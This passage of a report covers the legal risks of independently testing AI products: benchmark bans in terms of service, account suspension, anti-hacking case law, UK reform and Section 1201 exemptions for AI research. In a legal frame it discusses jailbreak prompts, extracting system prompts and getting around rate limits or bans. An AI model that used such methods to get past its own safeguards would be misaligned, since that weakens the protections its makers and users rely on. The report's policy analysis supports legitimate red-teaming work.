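Neither company's list of banned uses mentions benchmarks, but some smaller companies do ban them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) cover a service for training, running and evaluating AI models. They forbid customers to use it "for benchmarking or competitive analysis of the Service", or in any other way that is to the company's "detriment or disadvantage". Fireworks AI, the hosting company through which Cursor used Kimi, has almost the same clause, which is quoted in *Acceptable Use Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms.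 Luma AI, which makes image and video generators, forbids users to "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* (2026).

The table compares the three contracts.

| | OpenAI, consumer services | Anthropic, consumer services | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated access | Forbids automatic extraction of data or replies | Forbids it without an API key or other permission | Forbids tools that send requests faster than a person could, except through the API |
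| Getting around safeguards | Forbids bypassing rate limits, protective measures and safety mitigations | Forbids bypassing its systems or protective measures | Forbids bypassing measures that restrict access or use |
| Benchmarks | Not among the banned uses | Not among the banned uses | Forbids using the service for benchmarking |
| Competing models | Forbids using replies to develop them | Forbids using the service to develop competing products, including by training models | Forbids using the service to develop competing products |
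| Scraping | Falls under the ban on automatic extraction | Forbids crawling, scraping and harvesting data | Forbids copying the service by scraping, automated or not |

Google's terms for its Gemini API likewise forbid developers to use it to build models that compete with it.

Product-specific rules can restrict testing in unexpected ways. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which override the main contract where the two conflict, forbid users from distributing ChatGPT's spoken replies as a standalone audio recording. A reviewer who posted a sound clip to prove that the voice feature said something offensive would apparently break that rule, though posting a written transcript would not. Users also may not use the image features to help identify a person. This is a sensible privacy rule, but someone who uploads a stranger's photograph to see whether ChatGPT refuses to name them is already attempting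 a banned use.

It is hard to tell how common benchmark bans are. ConductAtlas describes Luma's clause as a type found on 281 of 352 platforms, but its examples of the type include a Tinder rule against displaying bank details, so the figure can't be a count of benchmark bans. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) is a much more careful survey of the terms of 86 AI products, collected between January and May 2025. It counts clauses on copyright and legal disputes, not limits on testing, so its figures are more useful for judging the possible consequences of a breach.

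### Four acts under one clause

Thinking Machines Lab's ban is a useful example because its wording is so broad. Suppose a tester wants to post a benchmark score, send 1,000 automated prompts, share some of the replies, and train a detector that recognizes the model's text.

Thinking Machines Lab bans the use of its service for benchmarking, so a tester breaks the contract even without publishing the results. Luma's ban is narrower, because a customer breaks it only by publishing. Thinking Machines Lab's ban covers benchmarking "the Service", but the company also invites customers to evaluate models on it, including models from other companies. Testers might therefore be allowed to score another company's model there, but probably not one of Thinking Machines Lab's own, because the company's definition of the service includes its own models.

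Posting the score raises a second problem because the company declares its whole service and the contract confidential. Information that is already public is exempt, but the company could argue that a previously unpublished measurement was not public.

Sending the 1,000 automated prompts does not itself break the terms if the tester uses the API and follows its documentation. Outside the API, the limit is the number of requests a person could reasonably make in a web browser in the same time. A script that spreads 1,000 prompts over a week sends about 143 a day. A person could send that many by hand, so the script might comply. But if the prompts make up a benchmark, the benchmark ban applies however slowly the tester sends them.

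Sharing replies is the safest of the four acts, because Thinking Machines Lab claims no ownership of them and one odd answer isn't a benchmark. But posting that answer next to a rival's better one starts to look like "competitive analysis", and the words "detriment or disadvantage" could cover any post that makes the product look bad.

OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* is more permissive. It generally lets people post prompts and replies, and OpenAI welcomes research on the API. But the company reserves the right to take "appropriate actions to protect our users" over publications about security or misuse, and it tells people not to share content that breaks its content policy or may offend others. A safety tester's evidence that a filter has failed is often content of that kind.

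The detector breaches the terms if it competes with anything the company sells. A detector of machine-written text doesn't obviously compete with a service for training models, though the "detriment" wording could again prohibit it. Anthropic's ban on developing competing products includes training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". A cautious lawyer would worry that this covers a detector, but it can be read more narrowly as covering only models that compete with Claude.

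An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* let customers train classifiers, which are models that sort data into categories, on its models' replies as long as they didn't distribute or sell the classifiers. A tester could have built a detector for private research under those terms, but not given it to the public. OpenAI's later contract for business customers still allows a "Permitted Exception" to its ban on competing models.

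Some testing methods break other rules on the same list. Thinking Machines Lab forbids attempts to "decipher any transmissions" to or from its servers. Fynn found the Kimi label by reading Cursor's network traffic, and doing the same to Thinking Machines Lab's service would risk breaching its terms.

### Losing the account

A company can close an account without going to court or proving any loss. OpenAI may suspend or terminate access if it determines that a user has broken its terms or usage policies, or that the user's activity could cause risk or harm to OpenAI or anyone else. The user can appeal to OpenAI's support team. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend access at any time without notice, and it also has an appeals process.

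Thinking Machines Lab decides "in our sole discretion" what breaks its usage policy. A suspended customer still owes any charges that arise during the suspension. The company normally gives departing customers 30 days to download their stored data, but not if it terminated the contract because of a breach, so a tester could lose a model they had spent weeks customizing.

The best-known account of such bans is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. It cited an article by Marcus and Southen, and Southen was also one of the paper's 23 authors. The paper therefore shows that good-faith researchers had lost accounts, but it gives no figures for how many had, or for how often companies leave testers alone.

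Longpre and colleagues also described the effects on other researchers, based on informal conversations among themselves and colleagues. Some people waited for others to go first, then copied whatever had not led to a ban. Some showed their findings only to close contacts. Researchers had an incentive to study milder faults, such as problems with text rather than more shocking images, because these seemed less likely to end their access. These are impressions from people who wanted the rules changed, but they fit the incentives, since a researcher who studies several aspects of one company's models can lose all of that work over a single test.

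Joining an official research program doesn't remove the risk of suspension. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* offers up to $1,000 of API credits, but applicants must still follow OpenAI's usage policies. If OpenAI warns or suspends a safety researcher by mistake, the researcher can appeal through the help center.

### Breach of contract

A lawsuit is a more frightening prospect but a less likely one. To win damages for breach of contract, a company would normally have to show that the breach caused it a loss. If a tester posts an accurate low score and some customers leave, the company would need to connect the two and then ask a court to compensate it for customers learning the truth. (Whether breaking the terms can also be a crime is a separate question, under anti-hacking law.)

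Companies try to make a breach expensive through their contracts. Of the 86 products that Newman and Sawicki surveyed, 75 had an indemnity clause, which requires the user to cover certain company costs. In 64 of those 75, breaking the terms was enough to trigger the clause, and 59 covered lawyers' fees. OpenAI's consumer indemnity applies only to businesses and organizations and concerns third-party claims, while Anthropic's applies to individuals and covers costs from an "alleged breach" as well as a real one.

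Thinking Machines Lab's contract generally limits what either side can owe the other to $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater, but the customer's duty to indemnify the company is exempt, an exception that a customer could easily miss. In theory, a tester who had spent $40 could owe an unlimited amount. The tester's lawyer would argue that the indemnity covers only claims brought by third parties, and might well win, but few hobbyists would want to pay for that legal fight.

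The dispute may also take place in private. Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, in 47 of the 86 sets of terms. Thinking Machines Lab requires confidential arbitration in San Francisco unless both sides agree on another place. OpenAI's clause is milder, since the hearing is normally by video and users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account.

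Companies often reserve the right to take the claims they care about to court. OpenAI can still ask a judge to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services. According to Newman and Sawicki, the terms of Janitor AI, a site for chatting with AI characters, exempt defamation claims and claims under the CFAA, the anti-hacking law, from arbitration. Those are two of the claims a company would be most likely to bring against a critic.

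The terms can also change during a test. Newman and Sawicki found that 83 of the 86 sets of terms allowed changes without the other side's agreement, and that 47 required no meaningful notice. DoNotPay added its clause on "test disputes" while Tewson was criticizing it. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes that seriously disadvantage users, which would give a tester time to finish. A tester who saves a dated copy of the terms before starting can later show which version applied.

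### Whether the restrictions would hold up

Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many of these restrictions. A software license normally works because copying the program without permission would infringe copyright, so the owner can attach conditions to the permission. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright largely doesn't protect a model's weights or its replies. If so, the company may have nothing to license, and a person who breaks the conditions hasn't infringed anything.

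The company could instead rely on ordinary contract law. But contract law is mostly state law, and federal copyright law can override, or "preempt", a state claim that is effectively a copyright claim. Henderson and Lemley think recent court decisions on preemption may weaken these contract claims too. They find that the anti-hacking law and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which contains Section 1201, offer companies only limited help. They also think bans on building competing products are even less likely to be enforceable than bans on harmful uses.

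The argument seems strongest for people who already have a model's weights or its replies, and it is weaker for someone who uses the company's own servers. Access to a server is worth something even if nobody can copyright the answers, so a company can reasonably say the user promised to follow its rules in exchange for that access. The way users agree to the terms isn't the weak point, either. Newman and Sawicki quote Lemley's 2006 observation that every court to consider the matter had enforced contracts that users accepted by clicking "I agree". The argument also doesn't help a tester keep an account, because a company can close it without a court's approval.

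OpenAI and Anthropic both ban reverse engineering (working out how a product is built by taking it apart) except where the law prohibits such a ban. Thinking Machines Lab instead uses its contract to ask courts to rewrite any provision they find unenforceable, so that it achieves as much of its original purpose as the law permits. A judge who thought a total ban on benchmarking went too far might therefore consider a narrower one.

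Terms that would fail in court can still deter people who never go to court. Newman and Sawicki cite earlier research showing this effect, which gives companies a reason to keep invalid terms. They therefore recommend that lawmakers consider penalizing companies that overuse one-sided terms, as well as voiding the terms themselves. They had copyright and dispute terms in mind, but the same logic applies to a ban on benchmarks, since a company loses nothing by including one and some testers will obey it.

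The companies have reasons for their rules. Limits on automation protect servers from overload and make it harder for rivals to train models on millions of copied answers, a practice called distillation. A ban on bypassing safeguards lets a company remove someone who is trying to produce harmful material without having to prove their intent. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers would have fewer ways to prevent misuse if these terms were unenforceable, but they would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI are harmful and ban those. That would be better for testers, though legislation is slow, and companies have to deal with abusive users in the meantime.

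Benchmark bans are the hardest terms to defend. A company might reasonably fear that a rival will choose an unflattering set-up, or that an old score will circulate long after the product has improved. Published scores can be misleading, as in the BridgeBench post about Claude, which compared results on six tasks with results on 30. But Paul Calcraft responded by publishing a better comparison, which a ban on benchmarks would also have forbidden.

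### Technical barriers

Even a tester who isn't worried about breaking the terms may be unable to run the test. For *Testing the Black Box* (2026), Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues set out to learn whether popular chatbots give different health advice to different people, and whether they tell people what they want to hear. They invented patients who differed in location, browsing history, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned established questionnaires, including one on attitudes to vaccination, into multi-turn conversations.

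The method made sense because single factual questions turned out to be a poor test for flattery. Chatbots tended to give everyone the same answer to those. They tended to flatter users only as a conversation went on, for instance when a user kept insisting that a symptom was nothing to worry about.

Conversations take much longer to run than single questions, however. Suppose a chatbot tells one kind of patient to see a doctor 80% of the time and another kind 70% of the time. A tester would need about 290 conversations for each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With four kinds of patient and five messages per conversation, that comes to about 5,800 messages, or nearly 100 hours of typing at one message a minute.

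Gorijavolu and colleagues could not use scripts to test consumer apps at scale. The apps' terms of service restricted large-scale testing, and so did rate limits, bot detection, CAPTCHAs (puzzles that tell people from programs), device fingerprinting (recognizing a computer by its settings) and traffic filtering. A tester who gets around these measures to collect data is likely to break the contract twice, by automating and by bypassing a protective measure.

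Testers may automate their queries through the API, but they could miss any advice that the app adjusts to a user's saved memories, cookies or account history. Testers who are careful to follow the terms therefore have reason to use the version of the product that is least informative about ordinary use.

Testing the app by hand is also difficult because nobody outside the company knows what the app takes into account. Gorijavolu and colleagues list location, cookies, past conversations, device and subscription level as possible influences, and they couldn't always fully reset a session. If two accounts get different answers about chest pain, the cause could be any of these or chance.

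The paper describes obstacles to testing, but it doesn't name the chatbots, report how often each obstacle stopped a test or show that any patient received worse advice. It is still useful evidence about testing, because a team with members at MIT, Johns Hopkins and the University of Toronto concluded that outsiders don't yet have a reliable way to evaluate these products in ordinary use.

Gorijavolu and colleagues want companies to disclose which kinds of user information can affect health answers, and to give each version of a product a stable label with a record of what changed. With such a label, Reuters' reporters could have checked whether xAI had changed Grok between their two rounds of tests.

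## Can testing or scraping an AI product count as hacking?

In the US, breaking an AI product's terms of service or reading a company's public pages is unlikely to be a federal crime by itself. The legal risk grows when a tester gets past a login, opens files that a company exposed by mistake, or continues after the company has told them to stop. The law is not fully settled, because several of the main rulings are preliminary or bind only some courts. Companies also use the law in threats that never reach a judge, as the circuit-design company Flux did against the electronics maker Adafruit.

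### What the law punishes

The part of the CFAA that matters most to testers applies to anyone who obtains information from a "protected computer" by deliberately accessing a computer "without authorization" or going further into it than they are allowed to. Essentially any computer connected to the internet counts as protected, and reading information can count as obtaining it. Most disputes are therefore about whether the defendant accessed the computer and had authorization, which the act doesn't define.

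The government can prosecute a violation as a crime. The maximum sentence for simple trespass is a year in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. The maximum rises to five years if, for example, the person acted for financial gain or to further another crime.

A company can also sue, but it normally has to show that the violation caused a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. Under the act, loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offense, so the threshold can be easy to reach. An engineer whose time costs $100 an hour would reach it in 50 hours. Courts disagree about which hours count, and in 2024 a court decided part of a lawsuit against a research group on that question.

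Judges interpret the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) the same way in civil and criminal cases. Because it is mainly a criminal law, they also apply the "rule of lenity", which resolves real ambiguity in the defendant's favor. This puts a company at a disadvantage if its case against a tester depends on an unclear part of the law.

### Fake job-seekers and the Supreme Court's gates

Alan Mislove and Christopher Wilson, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to find out whether hiring websites discriminate by race or sex. They planned to create fake job-seeker profiles and job listings, which the sites' terms forbade. They and others sued the government, arguing that the threat of prosecution violated their right to free speech.

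In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates of the federal trial court in Washington ruled that breaking a public website's terms doesn't in itself violate the CFAA. The planned research was therefore not a crime, and he dismissed the researchers' suit because there was nothing left to decide. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling because it came from a trial court.

The Supreme Court took up the law a year later. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Court ruled 6-3 that he had not violated the CFAA. Justice Amy Coney Barrett described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or can't enter a computer system, or a particular area of it such as a folder or database. Under this test,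 someone who is allowed to open a file doesn't violate the CFAA by opening it for a bad reason.

The ruling makes it hard to turn a rule about purpose, such as a ban on benchmarking, into a hacking offense. A customer with a valid account is allowed to access the service, whatever they plan to do with the answers. But the Court did not decide whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized or whether a contract can too. A company could still argue that its terms bar some people from the service altogether, for instance by refusing accounts to competitors.

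No court seems to have decided whether talking a chatbot out of its refusals is hacking. Under the gates test, getting a chatbot to write something its maker forbids looks like a breach of contract, because the tester was allowed to use the system and only received a reply from it. Getting it to hand over another customer's files looks much more like unauthorized access, because the company had closed that area to the tester.

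### hiQ's victory and defeat

hiQ Labs sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave, based on profiles that LinkedIn members had made public. In 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its scraping software, and hiQ went to court to regain access. The case reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Its rulings matter more than most to AI testers because so many AI companies are based there.

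In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit concluded that the ban on access "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to a website open to the public. On that reasoning, if anyone can read a page without a password, a letter from the owner objecting to the access doesn't make it unauthorized. But the court was deciding only whether to keep a temporary order in place, so it made no final ruling on whether hiQ had broken the law.

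The same court had been much stricter in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that combined people's contacts from several social networks, and it sent promotional messages through Facebook with its users' permission. It continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, and the court held it liable under the CFAA. The main difference is that Facebook required a login, while hiQ was collecting pages anyone could see.

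hiQ still lost its dispute with LinkedIn. In November 2022 the trial court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and by having contractors use fake accounts. A month later hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. It also agreed that LinkedIn could establish CFAA liability for the use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. No other court has to follow a settlement, but it gives companies something to quote in a threatening letter.

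### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers someone who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, takes care to avoid harming anyone, and uses what they learn mainly to make that kind of product safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify. The department also said that breaking a website's terms, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites, is not enough to justify charges.

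The policy fits a researcher who finds an unprotected camera better than one who finds a biased chatbot. Benchmarking a model, or testing whether it gives women worse career advice, is not obviously a search for a security flaw. But testers who only break the terms of service can rely on the other half of the policy.

The department can withdraw its policy at any time, and the policy creates no right that a defendant can enforce in court. It binds federal prosecutors but not private companies or the states, which have their own computer crime laws. New state laws on AI may not protect researchers either. According to Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), none of ten state bills on frontier AI contains a safe harbor for security research done with an AI model's help.

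### Companies against researchers

The closest parallels to AI testing come from disputes over social media, which often involve scraping. Scraping differs from ordinary browsing mainly in its purpose. According to the court order in *X v. Bright Data*, a browser fetches information to show to a person, while a scraper fetches it for another use, such as building a dataset.

Volunteers for New York University's Ad Observatory installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them and the reasons it gave for showing them. Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021. It suggested that an earlier FTC privacy order had required this, but the FTC's acting consumer protection director publicly rejected that explanation, noting that the order allowed for good-faith research. Facebook never sued, so no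 court decided whether the project was lawful, but losing the accounts damaged it.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that scrapes websites and sells the results. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled for Bright Data because Meta's terms did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out. Meta then dropped the case. The ruling interpreted Meta's contract, not hacking law, and other companies can write broader terms. It suggests that staying logged out protects a scraper from some contract claims as well as from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

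Of these cases, X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate comes closest to involving independent scrutiny. The center, which later counted Grok's sexualized images, had published reports on hate speech and misinformation on the site when it was still Twitter. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024), X complained about two ways the center had collected data. It had scraped 9,615 public tweets from ten accounts with a tool that used Twitter's search function. It had also allegedly used a European foundation's login to search Brandwatch, a service that analyzes social media posts.

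X based its contract claim on the scraping and asked for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the claim, writing that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He reasoned that the losses came from advertisers' reactions to the center's reports, which X had not claimed were defamatory. He added that collecting so few tweets could not plausibly have harmed the site, unlike large-scale commercial scraping, which can overload a company's servers.

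The CFAA claim concerned the Brandwatch login. Breyer dismissed it because X had not shown technological harm, such as corrupted files, and he relied on a passage in *Van Buren* that limits loss to that kind of harm. X had counted the cost of its internal investigation and its lawyers' fees as losses, but nobody had altered or deleted any data, and the servers belonged to Brandwatch. EFF describes the rejected claim as one about scraping public tweets, which makes the ruling sound more useful to scrapers than it is. Breyer did not decide whether using someone else's login counts as unauthorized access.

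A tester who entered an AI company's own servers might not get the same result, because the company could point to its engineers' work on the affected system.

X appealed and argues that its claims are about "data security" rather than the content of the reports, according to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on September 30, 2026, and its decision is pending, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The institute filed briefs supporting the center. A broad ruling on loss could make it easier or harder to sue researchers throughout the western states.

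The lawsuit may have discouraged research even though X lost in the district court. Breyer cited a survey of 167 academics and researchers that found more than 100 studies of X had been canceled, stalled or redirected. Over half of those interviewed said they feared X would sue them. X had also made its data harder to get by then, so the lawsuit probably didn't cause all of these disruptions.

### When an AI agent does the browsing

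Many testers now use AI agents to browse websites, and a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows whom a court might hold responsible. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends pictures of the page from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its store, and sued in November 2025.

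On March 9, 2026, the trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop, relying on *Power Ventures* and Amazon's cease-and-desist letter, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The judge also accepted the time Amazon's staff spent building tools to block Comet as evidence of the $5,000 loss.

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit canceled the order. Judge Smith (2026) wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. EFF (2026) had explained in a brief supporting Perplexity that only the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon. The panel quoted that explanation and concluded that Perplexity doesn't enter Amazon's system by receiving pictures and sending back instructions.

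Smith limited the ruling to the facts of the case and left open whether a company that controlled its agent more closely might be liable. The panel did not consider what counts as loss. The case has gone back to the trial court. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, points out that *Power Ventures* is still good law.

The decision protects toolmakers more clearly than it protects testers. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's post, raises the possibility that if the user is the one who accesses the site, a company that objects to automated testing could pursue the user instead. Smith's opinion offers users some comfort, since Smith doubts that Congress meant to make criminals of people who shop with an AI assistant. Smith also notes that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

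### Five acts and their risks

The ratings below are rough judgments based on these cases and cover only US anti-hacking law. They are not legal advice, and anyone planning a risky test should consult a lawyer.

| Act | Risk under the CFAA | What makes it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public pages while logged out | Low | Overloading the site, or getting around a barrier meant for everyone |
| Opening a fake account | Low to moderate | Passing an identity check, or using a real person's login |
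| Inspecting traffic from one's own device | Low | Using what one finds to enter the company's servers |
| Opening files on a misconfigured server | Moderate to high | Copying personal data, changing settings, or continuing after finding the fault |
| Continuing after a block or letter | High behind a login, lower on public pages | Disguising oneself to get past the block |

Opening a fake account gets a higher rating than reading public pages because it gets the tester past a login. If anyone can sign up, a false name or age arguably gives the tester no more access than an honest customer would have. *Sandvig* and the Justice Department's policy both support that view. ParentsTogether Action's researchers, who registered as children on Character.AI, were therefore more exposed to a breach-of-contract claim than to a hacking charge. If an app admits only doctors and a tester invents a medical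 license to get in, the company can argue much more convincingly that the access was unauthorized.

Reading traffic on one's own device is safer because the company has already sent the data there. In a 2022 case between Meta and the analytics company BrandTotal, a California judge declined to treat this as hacking. BrandTotal's browser extension had recorded data that Facebook sent to users who agreed to install it. Fynn's inspection of Cursor's traffic looks similar. The risk would rise sharply for a tester who found a password or access key in an app and used it to query the company's server directly, since they would no longer just be reading messages sent to them. (Contract terms and Section 1201 can still restrict inspection of a device.)

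A server left open by mistake is the hardest case to judge. A tester can argue that without a password it is as public as any web page, and the owner can answer that nobody could have thought the files were meant for them. The best-known prosecution did not settle the question. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and Daniel Spitler found that AT&T's website would reveal an iPad owner's email address to anyone who supplied the right device number. Spitler's script collected about 114,000 addresses, and Auernheimer gave them to the news site Gawker. A court sentenced Auernheimer to 41 months in prison. An appeals court overturned his conviction in 2014, but only because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state.

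When Benn Jordan and a 404 Media reporter opened Flock's exposed cameras, they probably reduced their legal risk by filming themselves to demonstrate the fault. Downloading a month of strangers' movements would have added little evidence and much more legal risk. The Justice Department's policy also favors testers who stop once the fault is clear, though Flock could still have sued.

Continuing to test after a cease-and-desist letter is riskiest when the company controls access, as with an AI app that requires an account. A clear letter can end the tester's permission to use the app, much as Facebook's did in *Power Ventures*. Under its policy, the Justice Department treats written demands the same way if the recipient has received and understood them. Testers can still report what they found before the letter arrived, because the CFAA restricts access to computers, not publication. *hiQ*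 offers some protection to those who continue accessing public pages, at least in the Ninth Circuit.

### Britain's proposed defense

UK law gives well-meaning testers less protection. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer to knowingly gain unauthorized access to a program or data. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The act has no defense for research, and prosecutors don't have to prove any loss. They could decline a case because prosecuting it would not serve the public interest, but a tester can't know in advance whether they will.

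Politicians have been discussing a change for several years. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, promised a legal defense for researchers who follow certain safeguards. The government confirmed plans to amend the act in May 2026, but people briefed on the proposal said the protection would be very narrow, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. It would cover only scans of internet-connected systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness, without checking that it was real. They would also have to be British nationals with a particular professional accreditation, which about 300 people hold, or 0.4% of the country's nearly 70,000 cybersecurity workers.

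The government reportedly worries that a broad defense would give criminals an excuse, but almost nobody in the earlier examples would qualify for the narrow one. Jordan would have failed on nationality and accreditation, and because he went on to open the cameras. Testing whether a chatbot protects children wouldn't qualify because it isn't scanning. Researchers would have to do the work themselves, so it is unclear whether they could use an AI agent. The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal. The CyberUp Campaign later reported, in *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*, that the government still expected to make the change through a forthcoming National Security Bill.

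In January 2024 a German court fined a freelance programmer €3,000 for using a password he had found in a company's software to look inside a customer database. He had reported the flaw, but the court still treated the password as a barrier he had no right to pass. The case makes it doubtful that Germany is less restrictive than Britain, as British industry groups say it is. They say the same of France, the Netherlands and Belgium.

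The claim is better founded for Belgium, which changed its law in 2023 to let anyone look for security flaws without the owner's permission, whether or not they have professional credentials. They must have no intent to harm or defraud, do only what is needed to prove the flaw, and quickly report it to the owner and the national cybersecurity agency. They also need the agency's agreement before they publish. This gives a company time to fix the flaw, but it could hinder a tester or journalist whose main purpose is to show customers that a security claim is false. The law also covers only systems in Belgium, so it offers little protection to a Belgian who tests an American chatbot.

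## Which other laws limit what a tester may copy, unlock or generate?

A tester who complies with anti-hacking law can still break other laws by unlocking copyrighted material, collecting personal data or generating an illegal image. Good intentions help under some of these laws but hardly at all under others. Several of the exemptions were written for universities or newsrooms, so a hobbyist who uses the same methods as a professional doesn't always get the same protection.

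### Breaking a technical lock

Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids people to "circumvent" a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A measure controls access if, to reach the work, people normally need to apply some information or process, such as a password or a decryption key, with the copyright owner's authority. Courts disagree about whether circumvention is unlawful when it has no connection to copyright infringement.

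A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, even if the owner lost nothing. If the court counted every request separately, a script that got past a lock 1,000 times could cost its author between $200,000 and $2.5 million.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One of them covers good-faith security research on software. The tester must have lawfully acquired the device or have permission from the system's owner or operator. As listed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, this exemption does not require a university affiliation, so a hobbyist can use it. For example, someone who buys an AI toy may decrypt its software to find out whether strangers could listen to a child's recordings.

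The same person would be in a weaker legal position if they decrypted the toy to see whether it had instructions to answer boys and girls differently, because that is research into bias, not security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that Section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for good-faith AI research that isn't about security.

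Another exemption covers text and data mining, the analysis of large collections of books or films by computer. A tester might want to do this to check a company's claim that its chatbot doesn't reproduce novels. But only researchers affiliated with nonprofit colleges and universities, and the students or staff they direct, may remove the copy protection. In 2024 the Copyright Office let universities give academics elsewhere access to their collections, but not send them copies. An independent journalist or hobbyist would have to work with books that have no copy protection.

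### The 2024 request for AI research

Researchers have tried to close the gap for work that isn't about security. In the rulemaking that ended in October 2024, a petitioner asked for an exemption for studying bias in generative AI models. The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, and a group of academics wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. They argued that account requirements, limits on the number of requests and built-in safeguards might count as locks, and that fear of lawsuits was deterring research. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research.

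The opponents included a trade association for app makers and the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They objected that the request was broad enough to cover any disc player with an AI feature, and that its supporters hadn't shown which locks they needed to break. They also said the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to lift.

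The U.S. Copyright Office refused the request, largely because it concluded that Section 1201 wasn't what stood in the way of the research. Its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives this reasoning and calls the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright. The Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

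The Office reached this conclusion by examining testers' techniques. Hacking a login system could violate Section 1201. Opening a new account after a ban probably doesn't, because the tester still enters a valid password, and most trial courts that have considered the question don't treat this as circumvention. A rate limit isn't a lock on a work, since it only limits how fast people can use a service. The Office saw nothing wrong with scripts that wait longer after each error. It thought switching between internet addresses probably wasn't circumvention, though it had little evidence on this.

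A chatbot's safeguards didn't qualify as a lock because users don't need a key to get past them, and almost any prompt gets an answer. The Office added that a "jailbreak" prompt, worded to get around a refusal, goes through the same filters as every other prompt and doesn't disable them.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed with the Copyright Office about accounts and rate limits. But it thought that using a jailbreak to make a model reveal its hidden system prompt could be circumvention, because the company had trained the model to keep that text secret. The Copyright Office doubted this. Extracting the system prompt therefore has the least certain legal status of the common ways to question a chatbot.

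The two sides also argued over evidence of harm. Supporters cited a study of jailbreaks that left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. They also cited the artist Reid Southen, whom Midjourney banned from its image generator. Southen finished his project by opening two more accounts, but Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. The Copyright Office replied that both cases showed companies' power to close accounts, and that nobody had identified a project that Section 1201 had stopped. Such a project would be hard to identify, because projects that never start leave few traces, but an exemption wouldn't have restored the accounts in either case.

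The Office was also cautious because an exemption might imply that testers who didn't meet its conditions were breaking the law. The refusal may therefore be more useful to an ordinary tester than a narrow exemption would have been. A hobbyist who is threatened with a Section 1201 claim over a jailbreak prompt can quote the Office's reasoning, which applies regardless of where the tester works. But courts don't have to follow that reasoning, and it doesn't protect against a claim for breach of contract.

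Researchers can try again in the current review. On October 28, 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office said it intended to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will need fresh evidence because opponents objected. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups that exemption and the other proposals into ten classes. Supporters must send evidence by December 7, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due March 22. The new exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

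Anyone can comment, and a short comment can be up to 5,000 characters. Winning an exemption takes much more work. Weinberg (2026), in *Unbalanced Interests*, estimates that in the last review it took dozens of organizations and thousands of hours for public interest groups to ask permission to do things that copyright law already allowed.

### Section 1201 and scraping

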